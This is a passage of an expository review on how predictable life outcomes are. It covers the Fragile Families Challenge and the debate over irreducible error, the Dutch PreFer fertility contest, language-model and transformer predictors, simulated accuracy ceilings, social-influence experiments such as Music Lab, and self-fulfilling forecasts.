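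The details that mattered in the interviews make this worse. One boy's landlord built a gym in the basement so that he could pursue his interest in fitness. If a survey asked about such landlords, almost every answer would be "no", and a model can learn little from that. Cantrell and colleagues worked with the same survey and removed variables with very rare answers because such variables tended to make the predictions worse. Each of their models used at most 50 of more than 15,000 variables.

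### An objection to the word "irreducible"

Yan and Rahal single out the interview study when they argue that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to a particular set of information. They worry that policymakers will treat a low score as a permanent limit and give up on preventive help that better predictions might one day make possible.

They propose a finer division, based on a common distinction in machine learning between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real chance. They imagine improving an existing prediction in steps. A researcher first replaces the recorded variables with the best possible ones, measured perfectly. She then corrects any mistakes in the outcomes the model learned from. Finally, she replaces the model's rule with the true rule that connects the variables to the outcome. Each step removes a different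 kind of epistemic error, and whatever error remains is aleatoric.

This scheme makes it easier to see errors in how the outcome was measured. The children reported their own grades, and some surely misremembered. Since the organisers scored the entries against those reports, even a model that predicted every real mark perfectly would have scored below 1. An average over several years would probably have put Charles much closer to the predicted 3.15, so part of the miss came from using one term's grades to represent his schooling.

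The table applies both sets of definitions to the cases. Yan and Rahal did not classify these cases, so the last column is this report's application of their scheme.

| Cause of the error | Lundberg and colleagues | Yan and Rahal's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Bella's father dies | Irreducible | Aleatoric, unless something measurable at age 9 foreshadowed it |
| One bad term sets Charles's average | Irreducible | Partly epistemic (outcome) |
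| Nobody asked about Lola's neighbour and grandparents | Irreducible | Epistemic (variables) |
| Hennessey's answer was too coarse | Irreducible | Epistemic (variables) |
| Too few children to learn from | Learning error | Epistemic (model) |

Machine-learning researchers don't agree on the vocabulary either. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, calls uncertainty aleatoric if more cases of the same kind cannot remove it, even if measuring additional variables can. By that definition, the uncertainty from Lola's missing grandparents is aleatoric, while Yan and Rahal would call it epistemic. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites earlier critics who pointed out that where an uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it are separate questions. According to *Position* (2025), which concerns AI agents built on language models, the error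 from a model too simple for the pattern can be called aleatoric or epistemic, depending on the definitions and on which models a researcher is willing to consider.

Someone judging a forecast can mostly ignore the labels and ask what would remove the error. A better question might have removed it for Hennessey, and a different outcome might have removed it for Charles. For Bella, it would probably have taken a later interview, when a prediction would have been much less useful.

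### What the Challenge entitles anyone to conclude

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) approach the same problem through the theory of psychological testing. A score on an intelligence test measures how someone did on those questions, and any claim about the person's intelligence needs further assumptions, each with its own evidence. They treat the Challenge as such a test and check the assumptions needed to support the strong claim that life outcomes are inherently hard to predict.

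One assumption, that the scores would hold for other families like these, is well supported because the answers were hidden. When the organisers repeatedly resampled the holdout data, the top-ranked entry for grades changed more than half the time, but this hardly matters because every entry scored poorly.

The scores would also have to carry over to other outcomes and other people, and the evidence for that is mixed. Studies of reoffending, death and long-term unemployment mostly find low predictability too. But Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite a study of people in their forties that predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53 on the Challenge's scale, although it predicted total income and employment status poorly, and another study that predicted which students would drop out with high accuracy. The Challenge covered mostly poor urban families at a volatile age, and "life outcomes" vary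 so much that a single conclusion about how predictable they are is unlikely to be right.

The strong claim also requires that the best entry came close to the best possible model for this survey. The 160 teams tried a wide enough range of methods, but a few thousand families are a small sample for 12,942 variables. Even though pooling the entries didn't improve the predictions, the data could still contain a pattern too faint for anyone to find in so few cases.

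Finally, the low scores would have to come from chance, not from missing or badly measured information. The interviews are evidence against this, since the cases of Lola and Hennessey involved missing and badly measured information.

Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They argue instead that many can be predicted better than chance, but that accuracy with the data typically available is very likely to be low, especially for young and marginalised people. An agency that has only such data can act on this narrower claim without settling whether outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

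Other writers go further than this evidence allows. *Predictability of Complex Systems* concludes that the Challenge's long horizon substantially lowered the theoretical ceiling on accuracy, but the Challenge did not measure that ceiling. N-IUSSP treats the wide spread of lifespans within social groups as a defining feature of mortality that better variables and models would not explain. The census study behind that article had no health data, so it can't test this claim. The survey study that included health histories supports it better.

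### Measuring luck directly

Researchers can start from a chance event and measure its consequences, rather than argue over the error that remains after modeling. *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course* (Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues, 2026) brings together three bodies of work that had developed separately. Sociological theorists increasingly accept that luck affects how people's lives go. Prediction studies find life outcomes unpredictable, and researchers name unexpected events as a likely cause. There are already thousands of estimates of how particular random events affect people's lives.

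In the talk *Luck and Success in Millions of Life Courses*, van de Rijt (2025), a co-author of the review, described a way to make such estimates. He and his colleagues compare the later incomes of pairs of people who led similar lives until one had a stroke of good or bad luck. They use survey data on thousands of Americans and official records on millions of Swedes to check whether the income gap within a pair keeps widening, as it would if early luck brought further advantages.

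Researchers can use estimates like these to calculate how much irreducible error an event causes. If an event that nobody can foresee happens to a share p of people and shifts the outcome by d for each of them, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance that no model can explain. As an invented example, suppose that 4% of children lose a parent between ages 9 and 15, that each child's grades fall by 0.6 of a point as a result, and that the variance of grades is 0.49. The deaths then add about 0.014, less than 3% of the variance. It would take nearly 30 unrelated events of that size to account for all the error that remained in the Challenge.

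If instead 30% of children had a bad term that lowered their grades by the same 0.6, the contribution would be about 15%. On these numbers, common setbacks like Charles's matter more to the overall score than tragedies like Bella's, although a tragedy makes a more convincing story in an interview. The calculation is also consistent with the failure to find a short list of missing questions, because a short list could not cover an error made up of many small causes.

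One shortcut is to treat whatever a model fails to explain as luck. The preprint *Unequal Luck* does a version of this, using the unexplained variance in regression models of education as an indirect indicator of good and bad luck. Yan and Rahal's objection applies fully here, because unexplained variance also includes learning error and the effects of anything the survey didn't measure. Lola's grandparents would count as luck in such a study until someone added a question about them.

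### How far the two sides really disagree

Yan and Rahal agree with Lundberg and colleagues on the mathematics. Lundberg and colleagues state that irreducible error is fixed only for a given task and that changing the task can reduce it, which is also Yan and Rahal's main point. Writing "irreducible given this survey" would have prevented most of the misunderstanding.

Lundberg and colleagues disagree with Yan and Rahal about how predictable life outcomes will be in the future. Lundberg and colleagues expect that outcomes will usually be hard to predict from long-running surveys, with possible exceptions where an earlier measurement of the same outcome predicts it well or the horizon is very short, such as a day. They call this speculation and ask for tests. Yan and Rahal write that life trajectories "may be trivial to predict in the future", and say that models using administrative records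 or children's essays are beginning to reach high accuracy. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that one of these models, trained on Danish labour and health records, beats simple baselines at predicting deaths but is only about 78% accurate.

The evidence so far favours Lundberg and colleagues. In the 484-outcome study, most of the accuracy for the predictable minority of outcomes came from an earlier measurement, one of the exceptions Lundberg and colleagues had named. But these results come from the kind of data whose limits Yan and Rahal already accept, so they are weak evidence about much richer data.

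Both papers recommend experiments that change one part of a task at a time and record how the error changes. Cantrell and colleagues cite both when they call for such work. If accuracy improves when a model learns from more people, some of the earlier error was learning error. If it improves only when the researchers add new variables, the old variables were limiting accuracy.

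## Testing whether more data or larger models help

Researchers can test whether more data or a larger model would improve a prediction by changing one of them at a time. To draw a learning curve, they train the same model on more and more cases and plot its accuracy on the same holdout data. They can also compare very different models on identical data to see whether a more sophisticated one predicts better. For a few outcomes, they can estimate a ceiling, the best score any model could reach, by simulating the sources of chance that have already been measured. The Dutch competition PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands), whose results came out in September 2026, used all of these methods on a single outcome.

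### Who will have a child?

Sivak and colleagues, who ran the competition, asked participants to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 at the end of 2020 would have or adopt a child in the following three years. Participants could use any information from two sources up to the end of 2020.

One of the two data sources was the LISS panel, a long-running survey of Dutch households with more than 30,000 variables on family, work, health, personality and values. So many people had dropped out that the organisers knew the outcomes of only 1,382. They used 987 of these people for training and held out the other 395. The other source was the government's registers, which cover all of the nearly 6 million residents in the age group. They record income, education, jobs, housing and partners, as well as each person's relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out medical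 records because they are too sensitive.

For the survey, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 valid models. Twelve teams worked on the registers, where access is tightly restricted, and produced 11 models. The organisers kept each household entirely in either the training or the holdout data, because partners usually have their children together and training on one partner would have given a model information about the other's outcome.

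The organisers scored the entries with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity, the share of events caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect set of flags and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall is very low. The invented eviction model, with a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.60, has an F1 of 0.41. F1 ignores the people a model correctly didn't flag, so a model can't score well on a rare event by flagging nobody. But unlike R², F1 has no fixed score for guessing. Flagging everybody scores 0.26 if the event happens to 15% of people, as births did in the registers, and 0.36 if it happens to 22%, as in the survey's holdout data.

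| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | R² | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, best entry | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Survey, stated intentions only | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Survey, basic demographic formula | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Registers, best entry | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Registers, basic demographic formula | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

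The demographic formula uses age, sex, education, partnership, whether the person has children, and the age of the youngest. Sivak and colleagues note that the best entries scored about three times its F1, but this overstates their lead. The formula flagged only people with a predicted chance above 50%, whereas several teams chose the cut-off that maximised F1. With its high cut-off, the formula had a lower F1 than flagging everybody. R² doesn't depend on a cut-off, and on the register data it rose from 0.15 to 0.35, which is still a large gain.

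Births are quite predictable by the standards of the Fragile Families Challenge, where the best R² for any outcome was 0.23. They would still be hard to plan around, because the best register model missed more than a third of the people who had a child, and 45% of those it predicted would have one did not.

Even this carefully run contest had some data leakage. Statistics Netherlands works out which unmarried people live together partly from the children they later have, so a few records for 2020 reflected births in early 2021. The organisers rescored the entries without the people who might be affected, about 4% of those who had a child. The winner's F1 fell from 0.59 to 0.58, but another entry's fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

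### More people

Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning register model on random samples of different sizes. Its F1 was 0.50 with as many training cases as the survey had and 0.59 with all 4 million, and most of that gain came before about 100,000 cases. They also increased the survey's training cases from 987 to 1,688 by using the registers to look up the outcomes of people who had stopped answering. Gains from adding survey cases shrank after about 1,000.

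A flat curve means that more cases of the same kind would hardly help that model. A model can stop improving because it is too simple or ignores useful variables, so a different model might still predict better from the same data. The winning register model used about 100 hand-picked variables. A more flexible model might do worse than the winner on 100,000 people and better on 4 million. Sivak and colleagues drew the register curve only for the winner, and they accept that other methods or richer variables could benefit more from a larger dataset.

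Another of their experiments gives weak evidence of this. They fed a register model's predictions into the survey model, and at first the register model could use only variables that both sources share. Training it on 1,600, 50,000 or 500,000 people outside the survey did not help, but training it on about 4 million raised the survey model's F1 from 0.63 to 0.65. Perhaps some weak patterns can be detected only with data on millions of people. But 0.02 is a small difference in a test on 395 people, where the margin of error around the best entry's score ran from 0.68 to 0.83.

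The Netherlands has no more people of that age to add, but researchers can reuse data from earlier years. The team that won on the survey added the same respondents as extra cases, using their data from three years earlier.

### More about each person

A model trained on fewer than a thousand survey respondents predicted births better than one trained on 4 million register entries. Part of the gap arises because F1 scores tend to be higher when the event is more common. Births were overrepresented in the survey because the organisers could count people who had dropped out only if they had already reported a child. Correcting the training data for this lowered the survey model's F1 to 0.68, and also matching the share of births in the holdout data lowered it to 0.63, still above the register model's 0.59. When the organisers scored both models on the same 395 people, the survey model also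 had the lower average squared error, 0.09 against 0.12.

The survey's main advantage was that it asked people about their plans for having children. A formula that used only whether people expected more children, and how soon, reached an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the 69 entries beat it. When the organisers removed every question about intentions and retrained the best model, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. For a model that used all the variables from 2017 to 2020, F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.54, even though thousands of other variables remained.

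Some of this success involved little forecasting, because one category in the intentions formula was for people who were already expecting a baby. The formula also weighted each answer by how well it predicted a birth. People who hoped for a child in three years' time were much less likely to have one by the end of 2023 than people who hoped for one within a year or two, so taking every answer literally gave slightly worse predictions.

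The best register model's recall also fell as the horizon lengthened. It was highest for births in early 2021 and declined month by month until the end of 2023, most steeply at the beginning. A single figure for "births within three years" does not show this decline.

Children's essays also contain information that ordinary surveys miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (Wolfram, 2025) used essays from a study of British children born in one week of 1958. At 11, the children wrote about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". A language model turned each essay into 1,536 numbers. A combination of standard learning methods then used these numbers, along with measures of vocabulary, readability and spelling, to predict each child's highest level of education by age 33.

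| Information about the child | R² for education at 33 |
|---|---|
| Parents' education | 0.12 |
| Family background, similar to the Challenge's simple formula | 0.18 |
| Genetic scores | 0.19 |
| Essay at 11 | 0.26 |
| Teachers' ratings at 11 | 0.29 |
| Essay, teachers' ratings and genetic scores together | 0.38 |

An R² of 0.38 over 22 years is impressive next to the Challenge's 0.19 for grades over six years. It supports Yan and Rahal's view that an outcome can look unpredictable because researchers lack the right information. Wolfram also reports an R² of 0.57 for cognitive ability from the essays, but the children took those tests at the age they wrote the essays, so this result is not a forecast. For traits such as motivation and behaviour, the essays reached an R² of only 0.03 to 0.11.

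The essay study gives less support to the idea that better algorithms will solve the problem. Teachers filling in a short form did slightly better than the language model, and a simple linear formula predicted about as well from their ratings as more complex methods did. Switching to text representations from a newer GPT model made almost no difference, although both GPT versions beat an older, smaller model. The comparison with the Challenge is also loose, because its participants had test scores and a teacher survey too, and because a person's final level of education is probably a steadier target than one set of self-reported marks. Only 3,399 of the 17,415 children had all the data needed for the main comparison, and Wolfram cautions that a British cohort from 1958 may not resemble today's pupils.

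### Larger models

*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish registers. Life2vec is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, and learns which items in a sequence tend to go together. The researchers wrote each job record and hospital diagnosis from 2008 to 2015 as a short "sentence" in an artificial language, with the date and the person's age. They first trained the model to fill in hidden parts of these life stories and to tell whether events were in the right order, then trained it further to predict particular outcomes. They presented the results as evidence against the pessimism that followed the Fragile Families Challenge.

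The main test of life2vec was to predict which of about 2.3 million working-age Danes would die within four years of the start of 2016. The researchers scored the predictions with a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, adjusted for people whose fate was unknown, such as emigrants. The coefficient measures how closely yes/no predictions match what happened, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Life2vec scored 0.41, 11% better than the baselines: life tables like those insurers use, logistic regression, and two older types of neural network. If the 11% is a relative gain, the best baseline scored about 0.37.

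That is a modest but real improvement on a hard task, since few people of working age die. However, the baselines did not include boosted trees, which build many small decision trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and which often perform best on data of this kind. The researchers looked at five people who died although the model had rated them among the least likely to die. Two died in accidents, two of cancer and one of a heart attack, and such deaths would rarely be foreseeable from job and hospital records.

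Life2vec also predicted how 9,794 Danes had answered four questionnaire items about extraversion. It beat an older neural network on all four, but by more than the margin of error on only two. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that much of the model's versatility came from the dataset.

PreFer provided the missing comparison, though for births rather than deaths. One team trained a transformer in the style of life2vec on about 19 million life sequences, and it scored 0.57 on the register data. The winner, a boosted-tree model with default settings, scored 0.59.

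Another team, Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, used a language model (*The Book of Life approach*, 2025). Most prediction methods need a table with one row per person, and much of a life doesn't fit into a row. It is easy to write that James lived with his parents in Amsterdam, spent half a year alone in Leeuwarden, and came back to live with Lisa, who had never left. Putting that into columns takes many arbitrary decisions and loses some of the story. So the team wrote software that turns register entries into plain text, and produced more than 100 million "books of life", each about three pages long, for 4 million people. A language model can read such a book and draw on what it has already learned about jobs, cities and families. The team calls the method a proof of concept with limited evidence of effectiveness.

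The contest result was weaker than it looks. The team's language model, Cruijff, also scored 0.57, but each book contained a phrase giving a boosted-tree model's prediction, and the team attributes the score mainly to that phrase. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues report that books without the phrase still gave better predictions than a simple demographic benchmark. Another entry, whose books contained the winning model's own predictions, scored only 0.50, although those predictions alone had scored 0.59.

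However, this was hardly a fair test of what language models can do. Cruijff was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024 far weaker than the best models of 2026. To save computing time, the team limited each book to basic demographic facts, the latest household and the last ten addresses, which left out nearly all the detail that was supposed to justify the method.

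The competing models did seem to reach a common limit. Of the people in the register holdout data who had a child, 21% were missed by all five top models. The organisers tried averaging the entries, training a new model on their predictions, and pooling their variables, but none of this raised the best score. As in the Fragile Families Challenge, the teams had apparently found much the same pattern, though many PreFer teams had started from the same ready-made file of 108 variables, which would have made their models more alike. The result also agrees with the 484-outcome study, in which Cantrell and colleagues tried thousands of models and gained little over a one-variable formula.

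The most favourable recent evidence for language models comes from a long-running German survey. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 survey members. They cut each history at a random point and had the model predict the next event, out of 20 types such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis, and the person's age when it happened.

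| Model | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Boosted trees | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Transformer trained only on these histories | 50.4% | 8.8% |

The gap between the two transformer-based models suggests that general knowledge can substitute for training cases. A model that already has information about apprenticeships doesn't have to learn what they are from data on 65,000 people. This reduces learning error, which matters most for surveys with few people. *LABOR-LLM*, a 2024 paper that treated the next job in a career like the next word in a sentence, had already reported a similar gain on holdout data.

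Guessing the next event is easier than making the predictions most decisions require. Some events follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start, and the test didn't measure how well the model predicts whether a particular person will, say, lose a job within a year. LifeSentence beat boosted trees by only about three percentage points at predicting what would happen, but by a large margin at predicting when. Even so, when given a specific future event to date, it was off by more than four years on average. LifeSentence still did better against boosted trees than Cruijff did in PreFer, but it wasn't tested in an open contest where rival teams tried to beat it.

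Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN also learn from other data in advance, but they keep the usual format of one row per person. Verhagen and colleagues describe them as competitive with older methods and sometimes better. Sivak and colleagues list no such model among the types of method their participants used, so we can't tell from PreFer how well one would do. The survey task would be a natural place to try one, since it has only 987 training cases and prior training is most useful when cases are few.

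### Estimating the ceiling

Some of the remaining error in PreFer comes from the biology of reproduction, where researchers have studied chance for decades. Sivak and colleagues used that research to build an artificial population in which they knew the cause of every birth.

The researchers copied each simulated person's age, partnership status and wish for a child from one of 1,231 women in the survey. Simulated people who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. Their monthly chance of success depended on their age and on a fertility level the researchers drew at random from published figures. Each pregnancy carried a risk of loss that also depended on age. People without a partner had no children. People who had a partner but did not want a child had one only if contraception failed, which the researchers assigned at random.

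They then trained a simple formula to predict births in this population from age, partnership and intention. Only these three factors and luck affected births, so only luck could make the formula wrong, and its F1 is the highest any model could reach in this population.

The ceiling depends mostly on how many births result from contraceptive failure. About 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned, but not all of those follow a failure that nobody could have foreseen. If failures cause 1% of births, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If they cause 17%, it is 0.86 and 0.88, because the formula cannot flag someone who neither wants nor expects a child and so can identify only 83% of births. The survey's figures are slightly lower, apparently because its simulation used 1,382 people and the one for the registers used 500,000.

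Chance in conception does little to limit forecasts of whether a couple will have a child within three years, because most of the luck in timing evens out over that period. For the birth to fall within the three years, the couple must conceive within about 27 months. In an invented example, a couple with a 20% chance each month would succeed more than 99% of the time, and a couple with a 5% chance would succeed about 75% of the time. The ceiling on accuracy would be far lower for a forecast of births in one particular month.

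The best real scores, 0.76 and 0.59, are well below these figures. To close the gap on the survey without raising more false flags, a model would have to increase recall from 66% to between 83% and 99%. Over the whole survey contest, the teams increased recall by eight percentage points.

Sivak and colleagues warn that the ceiling could be too high or too low. It could be too low because some of what they treated as luck may be predictable. For example, genes and exposure to pollution may affect fertility and the risk of miscarriage, and a model with that information could exceed the simulated ceiling. They doubt that anyone will have such data soon, since it would have to include biological details of individual menstrual cycles.

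They think it more likely that the ceiling is too high. The simulated people never change their minds, never separate, and start trying immediately. Real couples postpone, break up or lose a job, and single people meet someone. Chance plays a part in all of these events, and the simulation leaves it out. Some of the gap between the best models and the ceiling is therefore unmeasured luck rather than room for improvement.

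The ceiling for the registers also depends on data they don't contain. The simulated formula uses exact information about who wants a child, and the registers don't record intentions, so no algorithm could be expected to get from 0.59 to 0.88 using the registers alone. The survey's gap is a better guide to what might be gained, although its intentions are answers people gave in 2020, and some later changed their minds.

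This estimate holds only under the listed assumptions, so it doesn't contradict Yan and Rahal's argument that nobody can know the final limit of prediction. It puts a number on one source of chance, which the Fragile Families Challenge could not do. Few other social outcomes allow the same calculation. Reproductive medicine has measured how often couples conceive and how often pregnancies fail, but there is no comparable research on how often landlords decide to sell.

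The Dutch registers are updated continuously, so the organisers could repeat the contest for people aged 18 to 45 in a later year and compare the scores. Scores might rise because the models had improved or because births had become easier to predict. Running the 2024 winner again on the new data, alongside the new entries, would help to separate these explanations.

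## Checking how people react to each other and to the forecast

The Dutch researchers could estimate a ceiling on how accurately births can be predicted partly because one couple's luck in conceiving hardly affects another's. In many other social outcomes, people do affect each other. A song becomes a hit partly because people see others playing it, and an election result can shift after voters read a poll. Anyone judging a forecast of such an outcome has to check whether people copy each other and whether they react to the forecast itself, because either can make the forecast wrong even when it is based on excellent data about every individual.

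### Two songs and a known rule

Suppose two equally good songs, A and B, start with one fan each. New listeners arrive one at a time, and each becomes a fan of one song with a probability equal to that song's share of the fans so far. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The first new listener picks A with probability 1/2. If that listener picks A, A has two of the three fans, so the next listener picks A with probability 2/3.

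To find the chance that exactly k of n newcomers choose A, take any one order in which that can happen. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the denominators 2, 3, and so on up to n + 1, whatever the order. The numerators are 1, 2, …, k for the choices of A and 1, 2, …, n − k for the choices of B. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so

P(k of n choose A) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1)

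The answer does not depend on k, so after 99 newcomers, A is equally likely to have gained any number of fans from 0 to 99, with a 1% chance of each. Even a forecaster who knows the rule exactly can do no better than predict a share of 50%, which gives an R² of 0 and a typical error of about 29 percentage points. Better learning or additional variables would not reduce this error, because each listener's choice adds new randomness. In a chaotic system such as the weather, by contrast, fixed rules magnify tiny differences at the start.

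The same outcome becomes predictable soon after launch. The best forecast of A's long-run share is its current share, and when the songs have T fans between them, that forecast has an R² of 1 − 2/T. The R² is 0 at the start, 0.8 at ten fans and 0.98 at 100.

The urn exaggerates the effect of early luck, because every newcomer copies. Suppose instead that one in ten ignores the counts and picks a song by tossing a coin. A's share is then certain to settle at 50% eventually. But on average, an early lead in share halves only when the number of fans grows about a thousandfold, so early luck would still decide the rankings on any real chart. How much copying limits prediction therefore depends on how strongly people copy.

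### Eight parallel charts

Researchers can rarely rerun history to see whether a different song would win. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this by building a music website, Music Lab, and running several copies of it at once. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and were randomly assigned to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

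The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts, where nobody could copy others. They measured unpredictability by the average difference in a song's market share between pairs of worlds. Worlds would differ somewhat just because different people took part, so the researchers also split the group without counts in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves. The worlds differed more than the halves did. Downloads were also more concentrated on the popular songs in all eight worlds than in the group without counts.

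The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they showed the songs in a grid, in random order. The second time, they listed them from most to least downloaded, which made the counts hard to miss, and the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The songs and starting counts were identical and people were assigned to worlds at random, so no forecaster could have used facts about the songs or the audience to predict which world would favour which song. This is much more direct evidence of irreducible error than the Fragile Families interviews could provide. It doesn't measure how much luck there is in the real music business, where Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger because of advertising, reviews and media attention. They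 also noticed that copying makes success look predictable in hindsight, since people who can see each other's choices appear to agree about which songs are good.

### Posts and photos that spread

Researchers who can't create parallel worlds can build the best forecast possible and compare its accuracy with a simulated upper limit. Martin and colleagues did this for Twitter. They tried to predict how many times users would repost a link, using only what was known before the post went out. They trained their models on three weeks of posts from February 2015 and tested them on the last week of the month.

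Information about the content alone gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised it to nearly 0.2. Adding the average number of reposts of the user's earlier posts produced the largest gain, raising R² to 0.42 on all 852 million posts and 0.48 on a subset with complete information. Past success alone did almost as well as all the variables together, much as earlier measurements of body mass index and income did in predicting those outcomes in the 484-outcome study.

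To estimate the ceiling, the researchers simulated a network of 7 million users. Anyone who shared an item passed it to each follower with a fixed probability. They measured an item's infectiousness as the average number of further sharers each sharer produced. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of starting user and infectiousness, 8 billion in all. Any variation among the 1,000 runs of the same combination came from chance.

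When every item was equally infectious, and about as infectious as Twitter posts appear to be, the highest possible R² was 0.93, so knowing who had posted was nearly enough to predict how far an item would spread. When infectiousness varied by just 15% around its average, the maximum fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster knew each item's infectiousness exactly. Martin and colleagues think this is because more infectious items produce larger cascades, which vary more. Errors in estimating infectiousness also lowered the maximum. In one setting with identical items, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the error grew from 20% to 30% of the true value.

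The best real score, 0.48, isn't far below 0.60, which suggests that better models would bring modest gains. But the 0.60 comes from a simulated network, and Martin and colleagues accept that a more realistic one might give a different figure. They also treat each follower's decision as random, so some of what they count as luck may be predictable, as in the simulation of Dutch births. The Music Lab result doesn't depend on a simulated network.

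Seeing the first few reposts makes it much easier to predict how far a post will spread, as we would expect from the urn. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied 150,572 photos that users posted on Facebook in June 2013 and that others reshared at least five times. Because large cascades are rare, the researchers tried to predict whether a photo would reach the median final size of photos that had also reached its current number of reshares. That median was double the current number, and guessing would be right half the time because the target was a median.

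| Question | Guessing | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Will a photo with 5 reshares reach 10? | 50% | 79.5% |
| The same, using only the timing of the early reshares and views | 50% | 78% |
| The same, using only the photo and its caption | 50% | 56% |
| Which of ten copies of one photo will spread furthest? | 10% | 50% |

Predictions became more accurate as the researchers observed more of a cascade. They could predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would gain another 25 more accurately than whether one with five would gain another five. But among photos already known to have spread widely, the early reshares were less informative about which would spread furthest.

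The last row of the table comes from 983 groups of identical photos that different people had uploaded. As in Music Lab, identical content spread very differently, and one or a few copies typically got most of the reshares. Yet once a few people had reshared each copy, the model's prediction of which would be reshared most was right about half the time. The copies are less comparable than the Music Lab worlds, because the uploaders had different audiences and an early start helped. When people had uploaded a photo at least ten times, the largest cascade was twice as likely to come from the first fifth of the uploads as from the last fifth. Some of the difference between copies was therefore not random, even though it was hard to foresee.

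### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can change how people behave. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would cause people to act differently and so invalidate itself. In a survey of later work, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe predictions that help make themselves true as well as predictions that make themselves false. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, so the road is no longer empty.

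In a second music experiment, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the true popularity of songs, so that unpopular songs appeared popular, and let 12,207 participants choose among them. The false popularity was self-fulfilling for most songs, becoming real over time, but not for the market as a whole.

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern with the same mathematical argument. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) applied it to prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon applied it to elections. Suppose a forecaster publishes p and the outcome is then R(p), where both lie between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if p = R(p). On a graph of the outcome against the forecast, the diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. The curve R starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1. If the curve has no jumps,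 it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct even after it is published.

For example, suppose a candidate's share of the vote is R(p) = 0.55 − 0.3(p − 0.5), where p is the published forecast. If the forecast is 50%, she gets 55%, and each extra point in the forecast lowers her share by 0.3 of a point, perhaps because confident supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes 55%, she gets 53.5%. The only forecast that comes true solves p = 0.70 − 0.3p, so p = 0.70/1.3, or about 53.8%.

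The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but not that anyone can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how much people believe the forecast. If these voters reacted half as strongly, the correct figure would be 54.3%.

A pollster who doesn't know how voters react to a forecast could publish the previous result each time, if successive elections are alike. Starting from 55%, the forecasts run 53.5%, 53.95%, 53.8%, and each miss is 0.3 times the size of the one before. If each extra point in the forecast instead lowered the candidate's result by 1.2 points, a forecast of 52.3% would be correct, but the same method would produce 55%, 49%, 56.2%, 47.6%, moving further from it each time. Someone who knew the reaction could still predict the outcome, but it would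 be very hard to predict by trial and error.

Palacio-Vera adds a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. Some people, whom he calls hermits, do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam. Others, whom he calls trackers, do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant proportion of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If nearly everybody is a tracker, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. If everybody believes a forecast of a run on a sound bank, it can come true, and so can a forecast of calm. A correct forecast is then evidence of the forecaster's influence, and the forecaster may know nothing about the bank.

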